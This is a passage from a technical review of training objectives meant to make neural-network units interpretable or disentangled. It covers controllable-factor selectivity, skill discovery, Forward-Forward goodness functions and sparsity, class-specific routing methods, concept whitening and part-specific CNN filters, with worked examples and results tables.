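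Sawada (2018), in *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World*, added randomly moving obstacles to a simple world. A network trained on a version of policy selectivity still tracked the object it could control. In one setting, two units had correlations of about 0.9 and −0.84 with the object's horizontal position and almost none with its vertical position, and two other units showed the reverse. But the obstacles were missing from the reconstructed pictures, so Sawada added a second network to represent them. When both networks were trained together from scratch, their representations could mix up the object and the obstacles. Sawada therefore trained the network for the controllable object first.

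Some lost factors matter a great deal. A driver can't control a traffic light but needs to know its colour. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, isolated this problem with small images in which one corner patch switched at random between two values. The agent earned a reward when its action matched the patch, but it could not change the patch. A linear classifier tried to read the patch's value from the learned representation:

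| Training objective | Accuracy (chance is 0.50) |
|---|---|
| Predict the next representation | 0.51 |
| The same, plus a term for what the agent controls | 0.52 |
| Predict the next representation, with reward labels | 1.00 |
| Reconstruct the image | 1.00 |

Reward labels on only 2% of steps raised the accuracy to 0.77. Reconstruction also kept the patch, but it kept irrelevant features as well. The term for what the agent controls was unreliable even for patches the agent could control. Its accuracy there averaged 0.67, because one of three runs reached 1.00 and the other two stayed near chance. The worlds are artificial by design, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

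Ignoring some features can also be an advantage. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) study agents that maximise empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's choice of behaviour and the states that follow. They prove that such agents can learn representations that ignore anything irrelevant to control, such as the colour of a maze's walls. These representations still distinguish an unlocked door from a locked one, because the two allow different future states. They would omit Pendharkar's patch, because it changes the reward but not what the agent can do. The theorem concerns which states share a representation, not whether a single unit encodes a single factor.

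*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used $R^2$ to measure how well representations learned from a related objective identify the true state of a simulated four-legged robot. $R^2$ fell when the agent learned too few different behaviours. This is evidence that varied actions make a representation more explicit, but it doesn't show that they make its units interpretable.

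*CausalDreamer* (2026) is closer to Sawada's approach. It uses separate groups of units for controllable and uncontrollable information, and trains them together to reconstruct the input's representation and predict the reward. The uncontrollable groups do not receive the agent's last action. Separating the groups lets the model keep information about the traffic light, but several factors can still mix within a group.

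### Factors that move together

An agent may be able to control two factors but not separately. In the taxi game that Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues used, a passenger can move only when the taxi does, so any policy that moves the passenger also changes the taxi's position. If each position has its own latent, selectivity can't be 1. A network could raise the score by mixing the two positions or ignoring one of them, unless reconstruction prevents it.

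The available actions also determine what counts as a factor. Suppose one control brightens both lamps equally and another brightens the left lamp while dimming the right by the same amount. The rotated code, with latents for the sum and the difference, now has a selectivity of 1, while the separate code has 0.5. An agent with these controls would learn units for overall brightness and balance. Those units are easy to name, but they would score low on a metric that uses the two brightnesses as the true factors.

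The same problem arises in recent work on skills, which are learned behaviours that an agent can reuse. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes DUSDi, a method that splits each skill into components and assigns each component to one factor. It rewards mutual information between a component and its own factor, and penalises mutual information with the other factors. The penalty has a smaller weight than the reward, because in some worlds controlling one factor inevitably affects others. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) handles conflicts between such components by giving each factor an adjustable weight, so that the agent can prioritise one factor over another.

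*Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) points out a flaw in DUSDi's penalty. If a robot arm knocks over a cup of coffee wherever it moves, the spilled cup doesn't show which movement the arm made, so the mutual information is zero and the penalty doesn't apply. The paper's method penalises any change outside the skill's target, much as the denominator of policy selectivity does.

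They tested it in three grid worlds. In one, where the agent had to collect four tools from four rooms, skills focused on single variables covered the possible states 2.7 to 5.3 times as efficiently as ordinary skills, and about as efficiently as DUSDi's. The new skills did better than DUSDi's when side effects mattered. In a world where the agent had to get muddy to reach a treasure, only agents with the new skills learned to collect it while leaving few muddy tracks.

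These agents received position, tools and mud as separate variables, so the experiments show that an agent can learn to control known factors with few side effects, but not that its hidden units will come to represent them. Learning the variables from pixels is even harder when the objects change from scene to scene. Bengio and colleagues note that a fixed latent has no obvious object to refer to in such a world. They also note that separate detectors for red, blue, circles and squares can't distinguish a scene with a red circle and a blue square from one with a blue circle and a red square.

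## Training each layer to be active on real data

An agent can raise its hidden activations by changing what it sees. The Forward-Forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, instead changes the weights so that each layer responds strongly to real inputs and weakly to fake ones. This is each layer's only objective, whereas feature control is an extra objective alongside a main task.

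Hinton proposed Forward-Forward as an alternative to backpropagation, the standard training method, in which error signals travel from the output back through every layer. Yao, Chen and Kuo point out in *HCL-FF* (2026) that there is no evidence that brains do this. Backpropagation also requires the computer to store each layer's activations until the error signals return. Forward-Forward replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on fake data, and no layer needs information from the layers above it.

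### How one layer learns

To classify images, Hinton writes a label into an unused corner of each picture. *Graph Neural Networks Go Forward-Forward* (2023) explains that a picture with its correct label is a positive input, and a picture with an incorrect label is a negative one. The two versions of a picture may differ in only two pixels, so a layer has to detect whether the picture and label match to tell the versions apart.

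The layer's goodness is the sum of its squared activations, $g = \sum_i h_i^2$. Comparing this with a threshold $\theta$ gives the probability that the input is positive:

$$p = \sigma(g - \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta - g}}.$$

Training lowers the logistic loss, which *The Trifecta* (2023) gives as

$$\sum_{\text{positive}} \log\left(1 + e^{\theta - g}\right) + \sum_{\text{negative}} \log\left(1 + e^{g - \theta}\right).$$

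Suppose the only digits are 7 and 1, and each input is reduced to four numbers that record whether the strokes form a 7, whether they form a 1, whether the label is 7, and whether the label is 1. Unit P adds the two numbers for 7, and unit Q adds the two for 1.

| Input | P | Q | Total activation | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of 7, labelled 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Picture of 7, labelled 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

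The total activation is the same in both cases, but the goodness is higher when picture and label match, because squaring gives a larger total when the activity is in one unit than when it is spread across two. With a threshold of 3, the layer gives the matching input a 73% chance of being positive and the mismatched one 27%.

Four units that each copied one of the four numbers would have a goodness of 2 in both cases. The objective therefore favours a unit that combines a label with its strokes over units that represent them separately, which may be one reason units specialise in categories.

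For a unit with activation $h_i$ and input $x$, the gradient step is

$$\Delta w_i = 2\eta\,(1 - p)\,h_i\,x \ \text{ (positive)}, \qquad \Delta w_i = -2\eta\,p\,h_i\,x \ \text{ (negative)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A positive input pulls the weights of active units towards itself, and a negative input pushes them away. The factors $1 - p$ and $p$ shrink as the layer becomes more certain of the right answer, so learning slows once goodness is far enough from the threshold. With $\eta = 0.1$, one step on all four combinations of picture and label raises P's two weights for 7 from 1 to 1.05 and lowers its two weights for 1 from 0 to −0.05. P now responds more strongly to sevens, and evidence of a 1 counts against it.

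The next layer is trained the same way, with the first layer's output as its input. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the result as a series of networks with one hidden layer each, rather than one network with many. To classify a new picture, the network runs once with each possible label, so ten classes need ten forward passes. It picks the label with the highest goodness, usually summed over several layers.

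### Why squares

Many functions of the activations could serve as goodness, and Hinton's choice was largely a matter of convenience. Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026), in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective*, work out when it is the best one. Suppose that each unit's sum before the ReLU is normally distributed around zero, independently of the other units, with variance $\sigma_+^2$ on positive inputs and a smaller variance $\sigma_-^2$ on negative ones. The best possible test then depends only on the sum of the squares, and an input should count as positive if this exceeds

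$$\tau = \frac{d \,\log(\sigma_+^2/\sigma_-^2)}{1/\sigma_-^2 - 1/\sigma_+^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of units. With three units and variances of 2 and 1, the threshold is about 4.16.

Giannitrapani and Frezza then measured whether real networks meet these conditions. They trained convolutional networks to tell clean photographs from blurred, compressed or noisy ones. Average goodness was only 1.0 to 1.2 times as high for clean pictures as for distorted ones, and the two differed mainly in how the units varied together. In the first layer of one network, plain goodness ranked a clean picture above a distorted one 62% of the time (chance is 50%), compared with 72% for a score that took the correlations into account. So even after a layer has been trained for overall activity, much of its information about an input may be in the pattern of its activations rather than their size.

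Zhu, Qi and colleagues make the same complaint about squares in *Stochastic Forward-Forward Learning through Representational Dimensionality Compression* (2025). Their goodness function uses effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the responses fluctuate.

### Why activations are normalised between layers

If the second layer received the first layer's raw activations, it could succeed by copying them, without learning anything new. In the example with sevens and ones, P and Q output (2, 0) for a matching label and (1, 1) for a mismatch, so a copy would already have a goodness of 4 or 2, respectively.

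Hinton therefore divides each activation vector by its length. The two outputs become (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and a layer that copied either one would have a goodness of 1. The next layer now has to use the relative sizes of the activations to tell whether the data is real.

The choice of scale matters in wide layers. A vector of length 1 with $d$ entries has an average squared entry of $1/d$, so the signal reaching each unit of the next layer shrinks as the layers get wider. Giannitrapani and Frezza found that goodness in deep layers fell to nearly zero with 64 channels. Goodness recovered when they divided by the root mean square instead of the length, which keeps the average squared entry at 1.

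A drawback of normalisation is that it removes the length of the activation vector, which is the only thing the objective trains. Yao and colleagues call this the decoupling dilemma and measured it by training linear classifiers on the last layer's features before and after normalisation. They compared their method, HCL-FF, with DeeperForward, an earlier Forward-Forward network whose goodness is the mean activation instead of the sum of squares.

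| Accuracy of a linear classifier | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| DeeperForward, CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 76.9% |
| DeeperForward, CIFAR-100 | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| HCL-FF, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| HCL-FF, CIFAR-100 | 67.4% | 65.9% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in ten and 100 classes. HCL-FF loses less because it adds a contrastive loss on the normalised features, which pulls pictures of the same class together and pushes pictures of different classes apart:

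$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_a)/\tau}}.$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_p$ are compressed features of two pictures from one class, sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $\tau$ is now a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss averages over all such pairs and depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 54.7% to 63.8%, which means that much of the improvement came from an objective that doesn't reward activation.

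*Function regression using the forward forward training and inferring paradigm* (2025) avoids the problem differently. It uses a goodness function from Momeni and colleagues, the cosine between a layer's output and a fixed random vector. The output's length doesn't affect this score, so the outputs need no normalisation. But because the vector is random, it favours units regardless of what they detect.

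### Larger weights as a shortcut

Contrasting real data with fake data does not always stop the weights from growing. Many Forward-Forward networks use a pairwise loss, $\log(1 + e^{g_- - g_+})$, which depends only on the difference in goodness between a positive and a negative sample. With the values 4 and 2 from the example, this loss is 0.13. Doubling every weight changes the values to 16 and 8 and lowers the loss to 0.0003, although the layer has learned nothing.

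The threshold loss prevents this. The same doubling raises the goodness on negative data to 8, far above the threshold of 3, and the combined loss rises from 0.63 to about 5.

Giannitrapani and Frezza measured the shortcut on Imagenette (ten classes of photographs), CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Under the pairwise loss, the positive goodness of the fastest-growing layer typically grew by a factor of 119 to 217 over ten passes through the data. Under the threshold loss, it less than doubled. Yet the threshold loss did not reliably improve how well a linear classifier could identify the classes from the features, which suggests that runaway activations were a symptom rather than the underlying problem.

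What did help was a whitened goodness,

$$G = \frac{1}{d}\, z^T \Sigma_-^{-1} z,$$

where $z$ holds the sums before the ReLU and $\Sigma_-$ is a running estimate of their covariance on negative inputs. Multiplying the weights by a constant changes $z$ and $\Sigma_-$ in ways that cancel, so growth earns nothing. This version beat the pairwise loss in all nine combinations of dataset and depth, by 1.6 to 7.4 percentage points. On the two photograph datasets, it closed between 16% and 61% of the gap to backpropagation. The advantage over the threshold loss disappeared in the narrowest networks, with 32 channels.

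However, better features don't necessarily make the units more readable. The cancellation works for any reversible linear mixing of the units, including scaling. If $z$ becomes $Az$, then $\Sigma_-$ becomes $A\Sigma_- A^T$, and $G$ stays the same. Apart from a small term that keeps the calculation stable, the whitened objective is the same whether each feature has its own unit or every unit mixes all the features.

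### A few active units or many

Ordinary goodness, the sum of squared activations, also doesn't measure how activity is spread across units. The activations (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a goodness of 4. For linear units, this follows because rotating the activations doesn't change their sum of squares. A network could therefore satisfy the objective with one specialised unit per input or with broad activity across the whole layer.

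The difference shows up in Hoyer's measure of sparsity, which compares the sum of the activations with the length of the vector:

$$S(h) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert h\rVert_1 / \lVert h\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

For non-negative activations, $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the activations and $\lVert h\rVert_2$ is the length of the vector. The vector (2, 0, 0, 0) has a sum of 2 and a length of 2, so its sparsity is 1. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a sum of 4 and the same length, so its sparsity is 0.

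A goodness function can be designed to favour concentrated activity. A top-k goodness counts only the k largest squared activations, so with k = 1 the two vectors score 4 and 1. In *Sparse Goodness*, Yuksel and Sawaf (2026) conclude that the goodness function is the most important design choice in these networks, and that an intermediate, adaptive degree of sparsity works better than counting every unit or only a very few.

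In Giannitrapani and Frezza's tests, counting only the top 1% of activations scored about four points higher than plain goodness on CIFAR-10 and six points higher on MNIST, but slightly lower on Imagenette. Goodness still grew between 6 and 19 times during training, because doubling every activation leaves the same ones in the top 1%. A method that favours a few units may therefore need a separate change to make it ignore scale.

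*In Search of Goodness* (2025) compared many goodness functions and also found several that beat the sum of squares. The best function varied by dataset, though, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which functions gave units clearer meanings.

### Sparse groups that specialise in a category

Trained Forward-Forward networks often show sparse activity, although goodness does not reward it. Tosato et al. (2025), in *Emergent Representations in Networks Trained with the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, found that an input tends to activate only a small group of units, and that inputs from the same category tend to activate the same group. They compare these groups to the ensembles of neurons observed in the brain's sensory areas.

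Networks trained by backpropagation with a loss on the output did not typically develop these sparse groups, but the groups could appear when backpropagation was used to train a network on the Forward-Forward objective. The contrast in goodness can therefore produce sparse groups even when the layers are not trained separately, so engineers could try it as an auxiliary objective while still using backpropagation.

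This fits what Jermyn and colleagues saw in toy networks, where keeping units at zero most of the time was associated with monosemantic solutions. But sparsity across a layer is a weaker condition than monosemanticity. If every picture activates five units out of 2,000, any one of those units may still respond to both cats and lorries. And if five units all respond to cats, the layer encodes the category clearly, but the individual units may have no distinct meanings.

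It is also uncertain how cleanly the categories separate. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reviews earlier work and describes sparse activity, specialised units and clusters with clear boundaries. *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) trained networks on only the digits 0 and 1 and plotted their representations in two dimensions. The digits formed two separate clusters under backpropagation but partly overlapped under Forward-Forward. The plotting method, t-SNE, can distort distances, so both the clean boundaries and the overlap are weak evidence without a numerical test. The same study notes that earlier Forward-Forward layers sometimes classify better than later ones, so the top layer may not have the best specialised units.

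### Why contrast can make activations sparser

Yang (2023), in *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm*, asks what one training step does to the sparsity of a single input's activations. Take a step that raises the goodness of a whole batch. The activations of input $i$ change by

$$\Delta h_i = 2\eta \sum_k (x_k \cdot x_i)\, h_k,$$

restricted to the units that are already active for input $i$. Each input $k$ in the batch adds some of its own activation pattern, in proportion to how much it resembles input $i$.

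If the batch held only input $i$, all its activations would grow by the same percentage and its sparsity would not change. Any change in sparsity therefore comes from the other inputs. Yang's condition amounts to comparing two percentages. An input becomes sparser when

$$\frac{\Delta \lVert h\rVert_1}{\lVert h\rVert_1} < \frac{\Delta \lVert h\rVert_2}{\lVert h\rVert_2},$$

that is, when the length of its activation vector grows by a larger percentage than the sum, or shrinks by a smaller one. The table applies this to a layer with activations (3, 1).

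| Step | New activations | Change in sum | Change in length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to both | (3.1, 1.1) | +5.0% | +4.0% | Less sparse |
| Subtract 0.1 from both | (2.9, 0.9) | −5.0% | −4.0% | Sparser |
| Add 0.1 to the first only | (3.1, 1) | +2.5% | +3.0% | Sparser |

Rewarding goodness alone behaves like the top row if the other inputs together activate the units fairly evenly. Their combined pattern is flatter than that of any one input, so adding it to an input's activations evens them out. Yang tested how common this is in a randomly initialised layer of 128 units. Of the 60,000 MNIST training images, 59,993 met the condition under which lowering the batch's goodness makes an image's activations sparser. The theorem also works in reverse, so raising goodness would make the activations less sparse for nearly all the images.

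Forward-Forward raises goodness for positive inputs and lowers it for negative ones in the same step. If the positive inputs would add (0.2, 0.1) and the negative inputs would subtract (0.1, 0.1), the shared part cancels, leaving (0.1, 0), as in the bottom row. Contrast can remove the flat, common part of the change and keep the distinctive part. This is only one way to meet the condition, and Yang leaves open why most inputs in a real dataset meet it.

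Yang then trained a layer of 2,000 units with the full algorithm on MNIST. At most steps, more than half the inputs in a batch became sparser, among both positive and negative inputs. The share of inputs that met the theoretical condition followed the same trend as the share that became sparser, though the two did not match exactly.

Yang's theory falls short of explaining the networks of Tosato et al. It allows activations to become slightly sparser for most inputs at each step while becoming much less sparse for the rest. It also assumes an infinitely wide layer and a step size that shrinks as the layer widens. Under these assumptions, no unit switches on or off during a step, so sparsity can change only through the relative sizes of activations that are already positive. But Tosato et al. describe inputs that activate very few units, which requires many units to switch off. Yang also uses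 the plain difference in goodness as the loss, without the logistic function that slows learning near the end.

The choice of negative data matters as much as the activation reward itself. If the negatives are random noise, a layer can distinguish them from real data by crude properties such as smoothness, and the change that is left after the cancellation may have little to do with any category. Negatives with wrong labels force the layer to use the category. Yang suggests using the theorem to design better negative data but does not try it.

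### Giving each class its own units

Engineers can build specialised groups into a layer instead of waiting for them to emerge. The channelwise-competitive version of Forward-Forward divides a layer into one block of channels per class. Each block has its own goodness, and training raises the softmax share of the correct class's block. This version needs no fake data, because the other classes' blocks provide the contrast.

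HCL-FF builds on this design. Its early layers only have to distinguish broad groups of classes, while its later layers distinguish single classes. The goodness of a group is the average goodness of its blocks. Yao and colleagues present maps of each block's activity as built-in transparency. For their example picture, the early maps are diffuse and respond to several similar classes, while the late ones favour the correct class. But engineers chose the label of each block before training. The maps show how much evidence the network has found for "horse" and where in the picture, but not which features of a horse any single channel detects.

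The July 2026 paper on Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward (GCFF) makes the strongest claim about single neurons. The paper argues that because animal visual systems have highly selective neurons and learn by local rules, a local learning rule might also give artificial networks monosemantic neurons. It presents GCFF as an alternative to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which may produce a different dictionary on each run and assume that every concept is a direction.

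GCFF combines class-specific routing, which ties groups of neurons to particular classes, with contrastive objectives inside each class. A contrastive objective encourages similar responses to the two inputs in some pairs and different responses to the two inputs in others. HCL-FF's contrastive loss encourages similar responses to all pictures of a class, which discourages the features from recording how those pictures differ. A contrast within a class can instead encourage the features to record these differences. Two pictures of birds differ in properties like pose, lighting and background, so neurons have to respond to such properties to separate the pictures.

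The developers attached several trained layers to the representations of CLIP, a model of pictures and captions. They report that neurons become more abstract with depth, eventually representing properties of the surroundings regardless of the object in the foreground. The mean alignment scores over 430 selected neurons were 0.829 and 0.824.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look. The developers selected neurons for coherence before scoring them, so the averages describe only the best neurons. The best SAE latents on CLIP also had very high MonoScores. A fair comparison would select and score GCFF neurons and SAE latents in the same way, but the main text of the GCFF study has no SAE baseline. GCFF needs no labels for the level of abstraction, but it does use class labels, and a neuron that trains mostly on one class will probably look coherent for that reason alone. Assigning pictures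 to groups at random, while keeping the rest of the method the same, would show how much of the coherence comes from the labels. An untrained version would also be a useful control, as it is for automated explanation scores, because CLIP's representations already contain a lot of structure.

GCFF also differs from an SAE because its extra layers can compute something new, whereas reconstruction ties an SAE's latents, if loosely, to what CLIP represents. A neuron for "seaside" in those layers shows that one can calculate the concept from CLIP's activations, but CLIP itself may never use it.

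GCFF can also train a network from scratch, and its developers claim the best results of any Forward-Forward algorithm. On CIFAR-10 it reached 75.8%, compared with 87.9% for backpropagation. The other figures in the table come from Yao and colleagues.

| Method | What training rewards in a layer | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's Forward-Forward | High sum of squares on real data | 59.0% |
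| GCFF | Contrast within classes, with class-specific routing | 75.8% |
| DeeperForward | High mean activation in the correct class's block | 86.2% |
| HCL-FF | The same for groups of classes, plus similar directions within a class | 91.7% |
| ResNet-20 | Nothing directly; backpropagation from the output | 91.3% |
| Wider ResNet-20, as large as HCL-FF | Nothing directly; backpropagation from the output | 94.0% |

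GCFF's claim to the best results does not hold on CIFAR-10, where HCL-FF, published two months earlier, scored almost 16 points higher. The networks differ in size and design, so the table is not a controlled comparison. HCL-FF's accuracy also shows that training layers separately loses less accuracy than it once did, at least on small images, although Yao and colleagues still found it slower to converge than backpropagation.

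### Whether a class is a factor

If all these methods worked perfectly and every unit responded to exactly one class, people could name the units easily. But the representation might still not be disentangled, because a class usually combines several factors of variation.

A dataset might contain equal numbers of pictures of red cars, red lorries, blue cars and blue lorries. If a layer has one unit for each of these classes, each unit is active for a quarter of the pictures and carries 0.31 bits of information about colour and 0.31 bits about vehicle type. Each unit encodes both factors equally, so Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score is 0. All four units are equally informative about colour, so the mutual information gap is also 0. Explicitness is perfect, since adding the two red units together recovers the colour.

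The result reverses if the class counts as one factor with four values and the background as another. Each unit then encodes only the class, and modularity is perfect, though the gap is still 0 because the four units share the information about the class equally. Both lists of factors are valid. The class units are ideal for telling whether a network has recognised a red lorry, but two separate units, one for colour and one for type, would be much better for changing the colour without changing the type. They would also work for a green lorry, for which the class code has no unit.

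A reward based on class labels does not encourage a network to learn separate units for separate factors. If the reward is for telling red lorries from blue ones, one unit for each combination of colour and vehicle works as well as any other arrangement. Contrast within a class could reveal further factors, but if each class has its own neurons, a property such as "at the seaside" may need one copy for birds and another for boats, each responding to a combination of class and surroundings.

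The experiments so far can't show how often this happens. Giannitrapani and Frezza, and Yao and colleagues, used linear classifiers, which measure how easily the class can be read from a whole layer. This is a form of explicitness. A direct test would be to train Forward-Forward networks on generated images, such as those in dSprites, with one factor as the label, and check whether the units for that label also change with the unlabelled factors.

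## Rewarding activation on chosen concepts or similar inputs

Forward-Forward specifies which data should make a whole layer active. Other objectives specify which inputs should activate each unit. They use labelled examples of a concept, an ideal pattern of activity across an image, or comparisons between the images that already activate the unit.

### Concept whitening

In a linear layer, whitening can undo the mixing of independent factors except for a rotation, and rewarding squared activations can't determine that rotation. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) use labelled examples to choose it.

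Their module takes the place of a batch normalisation layer. It subtracts the layer's average activations $\mu$ and multiplies by a whitening matrix $W$,

$$\psi(z) = W(z - \mu), \qquad W^T W = \Sigma^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations $z$. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ then rotates the result, and its columns $q_1, q_2, \dots$ are the new axes. For each of $k$ concepts, the engineers supply a set $X_j$ of $n_j$ example pictures, and training looks for

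$$\max_Q \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^T \psi(z(x)) \quad \text{subject to } Q^T Q = I.$$

This is a plain activation reward, since it raises unit $j$'s average activation on examples of concept $j$. Whitening, centring and perpendicular axes prevent the network from increasing the reward in the usual ways, by enlarging weights or biases or by duplicating units.

The network trains mostly on the main task. Every 20 batches, a step on the concept examples adjusts $Q$ while all other weights stay fixed. The concept reward can therefore only turn the axes towards features the layer already has, and can't directly create new ones.

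Perpendicular axes are a poor fit for concepts that often appear together. Suppose that, after whitening, the average aeroplane picture lies at (1, 0) and the average sky picture at (0.6, 0.8). These are 53 degrees apart, but their axes must be 90 degrees apart, so the best compromise puts each axis 18 degrees from its concept. The average aeroplane picture then activates its own axis at 0.95 and the sky axis at 0.32. Chen and colleagues give aeroplanes and sky as a case where full decorrelation may be too strict, and suggest giving each general topic its own subspace and allowing correlated units within it.

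They tested the module on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 types of scene, and took the concepts from a separate set of cropped photographs of 80 kinds of object. Each run used three concepts, and each network needed only one more pass through the data after ordinary training.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
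| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Going from three concepts to nine reduced ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. One would expect a small drop, because a rotation loses no information and the next layer can adapt to it.

Chen and colleagues measured purity with the AUC, the probability that a picture of the concept activates its axis more than a picture of something else does. Near the top of ResNet18, the axes scored 0.993 for aeroplanes, 0.966 for people and 0.906 for beds, where chance is 0.5. Across 14 concepts and eight depths, the axes were generally purer than the best single unit of an ordinary network, and purer than directions that other methods found after training.

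An AUC as high as 0.993 doesn't rule out an axis that responds just as strongly to a second, unrelated object as to aeroplanes. Suppose an axis separates aeroplanes perfectly from 78 of the other 79 kinds of object but doesn't separate them from the last kind at all. If every kind has equally many pictures, the AUC is (78 + 0.5)/79 = 0.994.

An axis's name can also be misleading, because it describes the pictures that the engineers supplied and not necessarily what the axis detects. In the second layer, the aeroplane axis still had an AUC of 0.818, but the pictures that activated it most showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. The bed axis responded to warm colours, and a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on the aeroplane axis than on the bed axis.

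Labels without whitening were not enough to separate the concepts. In an ordinary network, pictures of different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.74. It was about the same when Chen and colleagues trained the first few units to classify the concepts, and fell to 0.05 with concept whitening.

### Concepts that nobody labelled

The reward applies only to the $k$ labelled axes, so rotating the remaining axes among themselves does not change it. The remaining axes are uncorrelated with each other, but the objective does not make them interpretable, and the network may depend on them more than on the labelled ones.

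In a medical example of this, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on 9,058 images of skin lesions to predict which were malignant, using two labelled concepts, a patient under 20 and a lesion of at least 10 mm. Balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, was 72.3% with concept whitening and 71.7% without. They then shuffled each axis's activations among the images and measured how much the loss rose. Shuffling the age axis had almost no effect. The size axis mattered more than about three quarters of the layer's 512 axes, but the most important was axis 76, which had no label.

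Axis 76 seemed to respond to the lesions' borders, judging by the ten images that activated it most. Doctors use an irregular border as a warning sign, so the guess is plausible, but it rests on only those ten images. Checking it would require a doctor to label the borders, which Chen and colleagues propose as future work. Concept whitening is therefore quite good at assigning axes to concepts that people have already thought of, but for other concepts it leaves the usual problem of interpreting a unit from its strongest inputs.

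### One object part per filter

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, train each unit in a high layer to respond to one part of one kind of animal. They do this without labels for the parts, which are expensive to collect. Each unit, called a filter, produces a map $x$ of activations at $n \times n$ positions in the image.

The method compares this map with a set of templates. For each position $\mu$ there is a template that describes the ideal map when the part is at $\mu$:

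$$t_{ij} = \tau \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{d}{n},\ -1\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from position $(i, j)$ to $\mu$, and $\tau$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Another template, equal to $-\tau$ everywhere, represents pictures without the part. The fit between a map and a template is $\sum_{ij} x_{ij} t_{ij}$.

With $n = 8$, $\beta = 4$ and $\tau = 1$, a template has the value 1 at its centre, 0.5 one step away, 0 two steps away, and −1 four or more steps away. If a filter outputs 4 at a cat's head and 0 elsewhere, its best fit is 4. If it outputs 2 at the head and 2 at a paw at least four steps away, the total activation is the same, but the fit with either position's template is 2 − 2 = 0.

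The loss for a filter is the negative of the mutual information between its maps and the templates:

$$-\sum_T p(T) \sum_x p(x \mid T) \log \frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x \mid T) = \frac{e^{\text{fit}(x, T)}}{Z_T},$$

where $Z_T$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering this loss reduces two uncertainties: whether the picture shows the filter's category, and where in the picture the part is. Larger activations can make the matching template easier to identify, so scale may still pay a little. But with the settings in the paper, all $n^2 + 1$ templates are equally likely, and the mutual information can never exceed $\log(n^2 + 1)$.

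Each filter belongs to the category that activates it most, and training, rather than a person, determines which part it represents. The network also multiplies each map by a mask, the template centred on that map's strongest activation, which erases activity elsewhere.

The table shows results for six kinds of animal. The part score is the share of pictures in which a filter's most active region overlaps its best-matching part with an IoU above 0.2, a stricter cut-off than the 0.04 used in Network Dissection.

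| Network | Part score | Accuracy, one animal against other images | Accuracy, choosing among six animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 95.4% → 93.9% | not tested |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 96.8% → 94.2% | 81.9% → 88.0% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 97.7% → 95.5% | 78.2% → 86.1% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 98.7% → 95.4% | 89.7% → 91.6% |

Part scores rose in all four networks. Accuracy fell on the simpler task and rose on the harder one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training make later learning easier. However, the modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer that the comparison networks lacked, so the improvements may not be due to the loss alone.

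A later paper, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), separates the effect of the mask from that of the loss. It measures how much the distance between a filter's strongest position and landmarks such as the head varies from picture to picture. As a share of the image's diagonal, this variation averaged 0.139 for an ordinary VGG-16 and 0.125 when another ordinary layer was added. It was 0.094 with the mask but no filter loss, and 0.096 with both. On this measure, nearly all the improvement came from the mask, which erases activity after the filter has produced it. However, the paper reports that the loss helped in the first of the two modified layers.

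The loss had a clearer effect on the activity before masking. In VGG-16, it raised the share of this activity inside the mask from 37% to 57%. However, this is almost exactly what the loss trains, and 43% of the activity still fell outside the mask.

The filters also repeated each other. When Zhang and colleagues labelled them by hand, 75% of the filters for horses responded to the torso and 56% of those for cats responded to the eyes. Nothing in the loss makes filters respond to different parts, so it can improve modularity while leaving compactness poor. The loss also assumes that animals share no parts, so cats' eyes and dogs' eyes need separate filters, much as class-specific routing gives each class its own neurons.

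### Turning MonoScore into an objective

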